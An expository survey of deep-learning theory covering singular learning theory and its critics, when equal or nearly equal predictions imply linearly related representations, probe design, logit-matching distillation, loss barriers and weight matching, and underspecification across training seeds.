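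Changes in the two quantities between neighbouring checkpoints tended to be positively correlated, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51 after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components. For the levels of the two quantities themselves, the median was only 0.15.

Much of the 0.51 correlation reflects a trend that the whole model shares. Ji and colleagues found that each component's Fisher trace correlated almost as strongly with the median causal effect of all the components (0.50) as with that component's own effect. The Fisher trace is therefore a better indicator of when causal effects change across the model than of which component is responsible.

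A much more specific measure was how the predictions respond to slightly scaling a component's output instead of its weights. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the causal effect. This is less surprising, because the causal effect is measured by setting the output to zero, which is a large change of scale. After adjustment for this measure, the Fisher trace had almost no association with the causal effect.

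#### Samplers that move too far

Ji and colleagues also warn that SGLD, the usual sampler, can leave the region that the theory describes. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, which changed the model's predictions. Pulling the weights toward their starting values strongly enough to prevent this made the samples depend almost entirely on the pull, so they carried no information about the loss.

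They therefore accepted only samples that preserved the predictions. Among other limits, the KL divergence from the original model could be at most 0.02 nats. Inside this region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and estimating λ amounted to counting the directions whose curvature exceeded a threshold. Effects beyond curvature changed the count by only about 0.03% at one representative setting. The count kept growing as the threshold fell, because there was no clear gap between large and small curvatures. On this evidence, a component of Pythia-1B has no single effective number of parameters, and λ added little information beyond the Fisher matrix at any resolution they tried.

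The study covers one model and mainly one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, components with higher λ estimates tended to have larger causal effects on the artificial strings, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

### What the theory explains

#### Training is not Bayesian sampling

A Bayesian learner averages over the whole posterior, which covers an entire hyperbola in the two-weight network. Gradient flow instead ends at one point, which depends on where it started. Real training is noisier than gradient flow because it uses small random batches, and with a constant step size this noise can make training resemble sampling from a posterior. Wang and Murfet cite some evidence for this resemblance but describe it as a hypothesis.

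Research on grokking shows why the difference matters. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and generalises badly, then suddenly starts to generalise after much more training on the same data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied it in small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime p. Each hidden neuron squares its input. For h hidden neurons, they derive a learning coefficient of

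λ = h(3p − 1)/2

for generic solutions, as long as h is not too large. With p = 7 and h = 20, the network has 420 weights and λ is 200, compared with 210 for a regular model. The difference comes from the rescaling symmetry of each neuron, so it is the same for all such solutions.

Cullen and colleagues analyse memorising and generalising solutions separately and find that the memorising ones have higher learning coefficients (λ). A Bayesian learner would therefore favour the generalising ones. In their experiments, estimates of λ from the training data also tracked the onset of generalisation. But the n in Watanabe's formulas is the number of examples, which stays fixed during grokking, so the theory can't predict when the network will switch from memorising to generalising. Cullen and colleagues attribute the timing to the dynamics of training and use λ only to rank the solutions.

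#### Finite data

Watanabe's formulas describe the limit as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the formulas' errors could be enormous at realistic n because networks have so many parameters. It also objects that the formulas require the singularity to be exact.

The two-weight network shows why an inexact singularity can still matter. Suppose the true product is 0.01 and x is always 1 or −1. The KL divergence between the truth and a fair coin is then about 0.0000125 nats, so it takes on the order of 80,000 examples to tell them apart. The posterior looks much as it would for a true product of 0 when there are far fewer examples than this, and concentrates near the hyperbola ab = 0.01 when there are far more. The best description therefore depends on the number of examples, n, and the limiting value of λ may not be the relevant one for a given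 data set.

Murfet considers the accuracy of the formulas an empirical question. Replying to a critical essay, Murfet reported that the free-energy formula had worked surprisingly well for small models with little data, but said nobody yet knew whether it would be useful for large language models.

#### Dependence on the parameterisation

That essay was Skalse (2023), *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why neural networks generalise from limited data. A low λ means that many nearby weight settings make nearly the same predictions, and this need not make the function simple or plausible. Skalse's example is a model that fits the polynomial

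f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

to a single point, x = 1 and y = 1. The constant function 1 seems the simplest fit, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because it leaves the most weights free to vary.

This is not quite right, because by Watanabe's rules each of the five coefficients contributes 1/2 to λ, whether or not it is zero. If there are enough data to determine the polynomial, λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial. Only the multiplicity favours x⁴, since it is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant function. But changing the model slightly, to θ₁x⁴ + θ₂³, gives the result Skalse wanted. λ is then 2/3 if the truth is x⁴ and 1 if it is the constant 1, because the loss is very flat in θ₂ around zero. A Bayesian learner with this model would learn x⁴ faster. Murfet agreed in the discussion of the essay that such models exist.

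The invariance that Lau and colleagues proved doesn't apply to replacing a weight with its cube, because the inverse of that change is not smooth at zero. λ also depends on the prior. Watanabe notes that λ is at least d/2 under Jeffreys' prior, which is zero at singularities because it is proportional to the square root of the Fisher matrix's determinant. For the normal distribution with mean θ², this prior raises λ at θ = 0 from 1/4 to 1/2 and removes the advantage.

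Patrick Forré, a mathematician at the University of Amsterdam, replied that this dependence is part of the theory. The learning coefficient depends on the true distribution, the prior and the parameter map, and for Bayesian learning it predicts the generalisation error. On this view, the theory correctly predicts that Skalse's model would generalise in an unusual way.

Murfet divided the problem into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than classical theory allows can generalise at all. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering this, if its assumptions hold in practice. The second is why neural networks, among all such models, generalise well on real data. Murfet said the theory was far from answering the second question, and Skalse agreed that this was the point of the criticism.

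One proposed answer to the second question starts from the spare neurons in the four-weight example. If a small network could have generated the data, a larger network has spare neurons and therefore a lower λ, so it learns the data faster. Skalse objected that this answer assumes real data resemble the output of small networks, which is what needs explaining.

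## When similar predictions imply similar representations

Two softmax models that make exactly the same predictions can have different weights, but under a mild condition their final embeddings are the same up to an invertible linear map. If the predictions are only very close, the embeddings can still be completely different.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

Let f(x) be the embedding of input x and g(y) the unembedding of output y, each with d entries, so the logit of y is f(x)·g(y). When we compare y with a fixed output y₀, the softmax denominator cancels:

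ln(p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose another model, with d-dimensional vectors f′ and g′, gives the same distribution for every input. Then for all x and y,

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, derive the linear map from this equation. Choose d outputs other than y₀, put their differences g(y) − g(y₀) in the columns of a matrix L, and put the other model's differences for the same outputs in L′. The d equations then become

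Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x)

If L and L′ are invertible, then f(x) = A·f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same matrix for every input x. By a similar argument, the unembedding differences are also linearly related, through the inverse of Aᵀ.

Only one of the models needs checking. If its embeddings span all d dimensions and L is invertible, the left side of the equation takes d linearly independent values as x varies. The right side can do so only if L′ is invertible too.

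For example, suppose the log-ratios of X to Z and of Y to Z are 2 and 1 in some context. Model A, with unembedding differences (1, 0) and (0, 1), must have the embedding (2, 1). Model B, with differences (1, 1) and (0, 2), must have (1.5, 0.5). In every context, the first entry of A's embedding is the sum of B's two entries, and the second is twice B's second entry.

A linear map between two models' embeddings preserves separation by a flat boundary, so if a flat boundary separates two groups of texts in one model, one also separates them in the other. The map can change angles, however. In the example, two contexts with the perpendicular embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model have embeddings 135 degrees apart in the other. The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which many applications use to measure similarity in meaning, is therefore not identifiable from the predictions.

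The condition on L is called diversity, and it requires at least d + 1 outputs. Language models usually meet this requirement easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 embedding dimensions. An image classifier with 10 classes and a 512-dimensional embedding doesn't meet it, because its nine unembedding differences leave at least 503 independent directions in which the embedding can vary without changing any prediction.

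The two models can have different architectures, provided they share d and the set of outputs. The theorem is about agreement between models. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) instead studies recovery of the hidden factors behind the data.

### Models with embeddings of different sizes

Marconato and colleagues removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal dimensions. They start by noting that some parts of an embedding may never affect a logit. Suppose embeddings have three entries, but the third entry of every unembedding difference is 0. The third entry of the embedding can then be any function of the text without changing the predictions, and a model with two-dimensional embeddings can make the same predictions.

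They find the relevant part of the embedding space by projecting the span of the unembedding differences onto the span of the embeddings. The dimension of this relevant part is the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank of the matrix of logit differences, which limits expressiveness in the softmax bottleneck. They prove that two models give the same distribution if and only if the models have the same effective complexity and compatible invertible linear maps relate the relevant parts of their embeddings and unembeddings. The irrelevant parts are unconstrained.

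This theorem helps explain which of the linear patterns found in language models must appear in every model with the same predictions. One such pattern involves a text s followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the embedding of the text and question together is approximately a linear function of the text's own embedding, plus a constant:

f(s + q) = B·f(s) + c

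If this holds exactly and f = A·f′, substituting gives

f′(s + q) = A⁻¹BA·f′(s) + A⁻¹c

The other model therefore has the same property with a different matrix and constant. Marconato and colleagues prove that if such a property involves only the relevant parts of the vectors, then either all models with a given distribution have it or none do. This property implies that a linear classifier applied to the text's embedding can compute the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers to the question, and the same result applies to this consequence.

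Another famous pattern is that the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". Within the relevant part of the unembedding space, two such vectors are parallel exactly when, for some nonzero constant β and every context,

ln(p(easy)/p(easiest)) = β·ln(p(lucky)/p(luckiest))

With β = 1, for instance, whenever "easy" is ten times as likely as "easiest", "lucky" is ten times as likely as "luckiest". We could check for this kind of parallelism using only the model's predictions.

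Parallelism in the full space may not carry over between two models with identical predictions, because they can distort the irrelevant parts differently. Yet researchers often see parallel vectors when they plot the main directions of variation in the full space. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions must be small in those models. The models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or training may favour solutions with little distortion, but the theorem doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

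### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Some models also add a bias to each logit. We can then add a constant vector to every embedding and cancel the effect by adjusting the biases. Identical predictions therefore determine the embeddings only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift). Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove this version and use it to decide what kinds of probe researchers should choose.

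A probe is a small classifier or regression model that takes a network's internal values and predicts some property of the input, such as whether a text is toxic. Suppose a researcher allows only probes that read a single coordinate of the embedding. The property might be detectable in one model and undetectable in another with identical predictions, merely because the coordinates differ. Lee and Kondor therefore require that an affine change of coordinates turn every probe in a family into another probe in the same family. Linear probes with a bias satisfy this, since if f = A·f′ + c, then

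w·f + b = (Aᵀw)·f′ + (w·c + b)

They also want the family to be simple, so that a successful probe reflects the representation rather than the probe's own ability to learn. They make this precise by requiring the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 family, and the degree 2 family contains all quadratic functions.

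Quadratic probes can detect properties that linear ones miss. In one test, a 64-dimensional representation contained two features, each 1 or −1, and each probe had to detect whether they were equal. The linear probe was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance, and the quadratic probe was always right. In another test, Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates and converted a fitted quadratic probe to the new ones by algebra alone. Its outputs changed by at most about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the same 50 products of coordinates before and after the change failed completely.

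The classification theorem covers only families that are closed under addition. A neural network with a fixed number of hidden units also keeps its form under an affine change of coordinates, but the sum of two such networks can require twice as many units. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out small neural networks as probes.

Lee and Kondor also moved 11 linear probes between real models. They trained the probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, aligned the directions these probes use with the representation of Mistral-7B, and applied them there without any labelled Mistral examples. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.97 for positive sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for jailbreak attempts. With a randomly initialised model instead of Mistral, the figures were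 0.51, 0.58 and 0.52. Since Qwen and Mistral make different predictions, the exact theorem can't explain why the transfer worked.

### Nearly equal predictions with unrelated embeddings

Trained models never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem would be much more useful if small differences in predictions guaranteed that the models' representations were close to linearly related.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee similar representations. A version of their construction with four labels, A, B, C and D, shows why. Each label has its own kind of input, and the four kinds are equally common. Each input's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as its label's unembedding, which has length ρ.

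- In model 1, the directions of A, B, C and D are right, up, left and down.
- In model 2, B and C have changed places, so the directions are right, left, up and down.

No linear map converts the embeddings of model 1 into those of model 2. The embeddings of A and C are opposites in model 1, and any linear map would keep them opposites, but they are perpendicular in model 2. A probe that divides inputs with a straight line can therefore separate kinds A and B from kinds C and D in model 1 but not in model 2, where A and B are on opposite sides of the origin, and so are C and D.

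The predictions, however, become more alike as ρ grows. The correct label has logit ρ in both models. The models differ only in which incorrect labels have logit 0 and which has logit −ρ, and the probabilities of all the incorrect labels quickly become negligible.

| Length ρ | Probability of correct label | KL divergence (nats) | Logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.776 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 7.1 |
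| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000004 | 28.3 |

The last column is the distance between the two models' lists of logits. It grows as the KL divergence shrinks, because errors on very unlikely outputs barely affect the KL divergence. The embeddings are the same in every row.

Nielsen and colleagues proved that such pairs exist whenever there are at least d + 1 labels. They measured linear similarity by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if each representation is an invertible linear function of the other and 0 if they are linearly uncorrelated. It is 0.5 in the four-label example because the two models share one direction, which separates A and D from B and C. In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

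The same construction applies to training. If every input in a data set has a single label, two models can both reach a cross-entropy as close to zero as we like while their embeddings are far from linearly related. The same problem may affect language models, since in many contexts only a few next tokens are plausible. But the proof shows only that such pairs of models exist, and training may rarely produce them.

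#### Two networks trained on CIFAR-10

To look for the effect in trained networks, the researchers trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Pictures of the same class formed clusters. Some clusters, such as trucks and automobiles, were neighbours in every run, but others changed places. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. These two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

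This pair resembles the construction, but the two networks' predictions differed substantially. The KL divergence between them was 1.13 nats in one direction and 1.12 in the other, which is very large for a ten-class problem. The experiment shows only that two networks with the same average loss can have quite different embeddings. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, so the clusters may have been unusually easy to rearrange.

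In other experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar embeddings, and their predictions were also more similar by a measure that takes unlikely labels into account. These theorems don't settle how often ordinary training leads to matching representations.

### Why logit distance works better

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replace KL divergence with a measure that counts every output equally. They first shift each model's logits so that they sum to zero for every input, which doesn't change the probabilities. If u(x) and u′(x) are the resulting lists of logits, the logit distance D is given by

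D² = E‖u(x) − u′(x)‖²

where the average is over inputs. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(d·μ)

Here μ is the smallest variance of the logits among the d directions in which they can vary. If D² is small compared with d·μ, the embeddings must be nearly linearly related. In the four-label example, D² = 2ρ² and μ = ρ², so the lower bound is 0 for every ρ. The bound therefore doesn't falsely imply that the embeddings are nearly linearly related as the KL divergence approaches 0.

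They also bound a stricter measure of dissimilarity, which is zero only if a single map relates both the embeddings and the unembeddings as the exact theorem requires. That bound is proportional to D divided by the smallest singular value found among the matrices L for all possible choices of outputs. With tens of thousands of tokens, at least one of these matrices will probably be nearly singular, which would make the bound very weak.

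#### How small the KL divergence would have to be

KL divergence can bound logit distance if no probability is too small. Suppose both models give every output a probability of at least τ for almost every input, where τ is below 1/3. Then

D² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ)·KL

For τ = 0.00001, ln τ is about −11.5, so the factor is 4 × 132.5/0.00001, or about 53 million. The bound therefore guarantees a logit distance of at most 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.00000002 nats. The earlier estimates of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's divergence from the true distribution of text are more than a million times as large.

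Even this value of τ is optimistic for a language model. With 50,000 tokens, the least likely one has a probability of at most 0.00002, and in most contexts far less. A better proof wouldn't help much, because Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors. For language models, then, a measured KL divergence alone provides almost no evidence about whether the embeddings are linearly related.

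#### Distillation experiments

The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a student model to imitate a teacher, usually by minimising the KL divergence between their predictions. The counterexample implies that the student could match these predictions closely and still lack properties that a linear probe could read from the teacher's representations.

To test this, they trained students to match either the teacher's probabilities, using KL divergence, or its logits, using the average absolute difference. They used an artificial data set with seven labels, the 100-class image set CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird pictures. The SUB teacher learned to predict both the bird's class and an attribute such as the colour of its crest, and a linear classifier could predict the attribute from its embeddings with 92% accuracy. The students learned only from the teacher's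 class predictions.

| Data set | Student matches | Class accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Probabilities | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Artificial | Logits | 99.9% | 1.00 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logits | 49.2% | 0.77 | – |
| SUB | Probabilities | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Logits | 92% | 0.99 | 75% |

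On SUB, the two students named birds about equally well. But a linear classifier recovered the attribute from the logit-trained student's embeddings 75% of the time, compared with 6% for the KL-trained student and 3% for guessing. Training on squared logit differences gave similar results, with 72% on the attributes.

The comparison doesn't control for how closely the students imitate the teacher. On the artificial data and SUB, the students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, so some of the gap may come from poor optimisation rather than from what KL divergence doesn't measure. Matching logits also has a drawback, because the student must copy the teacher's logits for unlikely outputs even when they are noise. All three tests used classifiers, so it isn't yet clear how much the choice of loss matters for distilling language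 models.

### The theorems stop at the last layer

All these results concern the final embeddings and unembeddings. The proofs work because the embedding affects the output only through its inner products with the unembeddings. An earlier layer's values pass through further nonlinear layers, which could differ between two models and still produce the same final embeddings. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of earlier layers as an open problem, and Lee and Kondor note that the relevant changes of coordinates in those layers need not be affine.

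Roeder and colleagues used about 2,000 sentences to measure how strongly representations correlate between the four released sizes of GPT-2. The correlations were much stronger at the final layer than at three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, although its exact form doesn't apply here because the models have different embedding sizes and make different predictions.

### One picture drawn by two different networks

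*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how different the earlier layers can be. Each of its networks draws a single picture. The network takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs, and outputs three numbers that determine the pixel's colour. Because each set of inputs corresponds to a pixel, we can also display any hidden neuron's values as a picture, which shows how the neuron responds to every possible set of inputs.

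One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed their underlying networks to produce the next generation. The algorithm could add neurons and connections as well as change weights. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The resulting picture was effectively identical.

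The hidden neurons differed between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers and persisted, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two sides did not become symmetric until the output layer, and many neurons had irregular, finely detailed patterns that did not resemble a skull.

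Adjusting a single weight in the evolved network sometimes changed the height of the mouth or made one eye wink, but the picture usually remained a recognisable skull. In the trained network, such adjustments distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between evolved and trained networks that draw a butterfly.

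This example is consistent with the linear theorem. The networks output three colour values rather than a distribution over many tokens, so even the final hidden layer can vary in ways the outputs don't constrain. The example does show that networks can compute nearly the same function, on all the inputs of interest, in very different ways internally.

#### Objections to generalising

Kumar and colleagues think the fine irregular patterns make it unlikely that a rotation of coordinates would reveal the same features in the trained network as in the evolved one. They also looked at the main directions of variation instead of individual neurons, and moved the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disordered, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. These checks are evidence against a simple rotation, but they can't exclude every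 nonlinear change of coordinates.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The evolved network started small and grew, and people chose its ancestors without a fixed target. Users may have favoured networks whose offspring looked interesting, which would favour weights that produce sensible variations. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent alone, citing an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the original networks.

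Training a network on one picture does little to favour learning about symmetry in general. Training on many skulls might favour a shared rule, because storing each side separately would take up more and more of the network's capacity. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it to future experiments.

Their evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. They take this as a sign that it used different procedures for different objects, though its errors could have other causes. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly. They acknowledge that it might have learned one general procedure or just covered more cases, and we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

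Later experiments suggest that the contrast is less absolute than it appears from the skull example. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of the human users. Changing single weights in one of the resulting skull networks mostly altered the image smoothly and left it resembling a skull, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can also reach well-organised solutions to this kind of task, but only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

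## What separately trained networks have in common

The two skull networks came from very different procedures, but ordinary training runs often differ only in a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Two such runs may learn the same function with different weights, or different functions that score similarly. Symmetries can make the weights of two equivalent networks look unrelated, so researchers try to undo the symmetries before comparing the networks.

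### Loss barriers

The usual test is to mix the weights of the two networks. If θ_A and θ_B are two settings of the same architecture, the straight line between them consists of the settings

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, for λ from 0 to 1

The loss barrier between two networks is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average loss of the two networks. Some papers subtract a weighted average instead, which makes little difference if the two networks have similar losses. Two networks with similar losses are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

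Networks that compute the same function can have a high loss barrier between them. In the two-weight network sigmoid(a·b·x), the settings (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both predict 0.953 at x = 0.5, but their midpoint is (0, 0), which predicts 0.5. If 0.953 is the true probability, the loss rises from 0.19 nats at either setting to 0.69 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 0.50. Flipping the signs of both weights in one network removes the barrier by making the two settings identical. Between (2, 3) and (1, 6), the barrier is only 0.003 because the product ab stays between 6 and 6.75.

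Reordering neurons causes a similar problem. If we average the weights of a network with two hidden neurons and a copy with those neurons swapped, the two neurons become identical, and the averaged network can only compute what a network with one hidden neuron can.

### Weight matching

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that we can reorder the neurons of most networks found by stochastic gradient descent so that no barriers remain between the networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested this in *Git Re-Basin* with weight matching, which reorders one network's neurons to bring its weights as close as possible to another's.

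Suppose network A is the earlier two-neuron classifier. We write each neuron as a list of its two incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight, so A has (1, 2, −1, 1) and (3, −1, −3, −0.5). Network B, from another run, has (2.8, −1.1, −2.9, −0.6) and (1.1, 1.9, −0.8, 0.9). The table gives the inner product of each list from A with each list from B.

| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
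| A's neuron 1 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| A's neuron 2 | 18.5 | 3.35 |

Keeping B's order gives a total of 2.9 + 3.35 = 6.25, and swapping its neurons gives 6.6 + 18.5 = 25.1, so we swap them. The highest total also gives the smallest distance between the two networks, because reordering doesn't change the size of B's weights. Fast algorithms can find the best pairing even for large layers.

With more hidden layers, reordering one layer also rearranges the incoming weights of the next. The total to maximise is

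⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, P₃W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩ + …

where each P is a permutation matrix and ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices, so they use an approximate procedure:

1. Start with B's neurons in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer at random and hold the order of the other layers fixed. Score every pair of neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights, and find the best pairing.
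3. Do the same for each remaining hidden layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The total never decreases, and there are finitely many orderings, so the procedure stops, though not necessarily at the best ordering. It needs no data and usually takes seconds to a few minutes.

Weight matching eliminated the barrier between sufficiently wide ResNet image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, but not between networks of ordinary width. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier by 67%. They also constructed low-loss weights that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the conjecture can hold only for the kinds of solutions that training tends to find.

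### Aligning transformers

Transformers have other symmetries besides reordering, including rotations of the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) combines these symmetries in a method called learned matching. The method starts from the result of weight matching and repeatedly mixes the two networks, with λ chosen at random between 0.4 and 0.6. At each step, it adjusts the symmetry transformation by gradient descent to lower the mixture's loss on training data.

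They tested small image transformers and a six-layer version of GPT-2. The table gives the barriers in nats.

| Method | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mixing | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

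Learned matching left the order of the heads and neurons essentially unchanged. Most of its advantage over weight matching came from small corrections to the rotation.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied a similar method to public language models with up to 7 billion parameters, but transformed both networks instead of only one.

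| Pair of models | Barrier with direct mixing | Barrier after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on a corpus called the Pile and the other on a version of it with duplicates removed. The two HF-1.8B models were trained on different corpora. Model size alone doesn't explain the results, since the barrier for OLMo-7B is more than eight times the barrier for Pythia-6.9B.

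The barriers are low partly because Li and Shen used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, both to fit the transformations and to measure the barriers. For Pythia-6.9B, the perplexity is about 13 at both ends, 9.7 a tenth of the way along the line, and 15.7 in the middle. Mixtures near the ends do better than either original model because the fitting adapted them to WikiText. The loss in the middle is 0.48 nats higher than for those mixtures, compared with 0.18 nats higher than for the original models.

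The mixtures also lost other abilities. On a test of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scored 83.9%, the matched mixture 64.4% and the unmatched mixture 35.5%.

A high barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions, since a better alignment may exist. Li and Shen prove that for any mixture made by transforming both networks, transforming only one can produce a mixture that computes the same function. Transforming both still lowered the barrier for Pythia-1B from 0.28 to 0.23, because it made a better alignment easier to find.

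### What a low barrier leaves open

A low barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute the same function either. Suppose the data are flips of a fair coin and each model has one parameter, the logit of heads. If one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6, every logit between theirs has a lower expected loss than both, so the barrier is zero although the predictions differ.

Two networks can make the same predictions on all the data and different predictions elsewhere. In the earlier house-price regression, where x₁ = x₂ for every house, the coefficients (5, 0), (0, 5) and every weighted average of them give the same predictions for those houses. For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, however, (5, 0) gives a prediction of 5 and (0, 5) gives 0.

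Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study this problem inside networks, where the vectors that enter a layer often occupy only a small part of the available space. Some architectures fix a few weights at random constants so that neurons are no longer interchangeable, but separate training runs may still assign features to neurons differently. For example, a neuron that can't read one pixel may be able to estimate its brightness from correlated pixels. This can require larger weights, and training tends to favour small ones. According to Bürgin and colleagues, runs therefore assign features consistently only when reassigning them would require sufficiently larger weights.

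Barriers contain some information about how networks work. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) proves, under certain assumptions, that no reordering can linearly connect two networks that rely on features of different complexity. But it notes that networks relying on different features of equal complexity might be connected.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

A more direct way to compare runs is to look at their answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples like the training data, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two runs gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average.

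They then used sentences designed to expose shallow shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Accuracy on such examples ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, compared with 50% for guessing. The runs clearly relied on the shortcut to different degrees, and even the best one had not fully learned the distinction between subject and object.

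These differences were also visible in the weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis in which Juneja and colleagues found that loss barriers divided the 100 models into almost the same groups as accuracy on the shared-word examples did.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in other applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. They trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary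 pictures poorly predicted which models would do better on the distorted ones.

On average, two of these classifiers disagreed on 16% of ImageNet pictures. If their errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 37% of the pictures, so they share many errors. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, they disagreed on 51%. Their accuracy was only 26% on ObjectNet, which leaves much more room for different wrong answers. But the models' ObjectNet accuracies also differed by more than random errors would produce.

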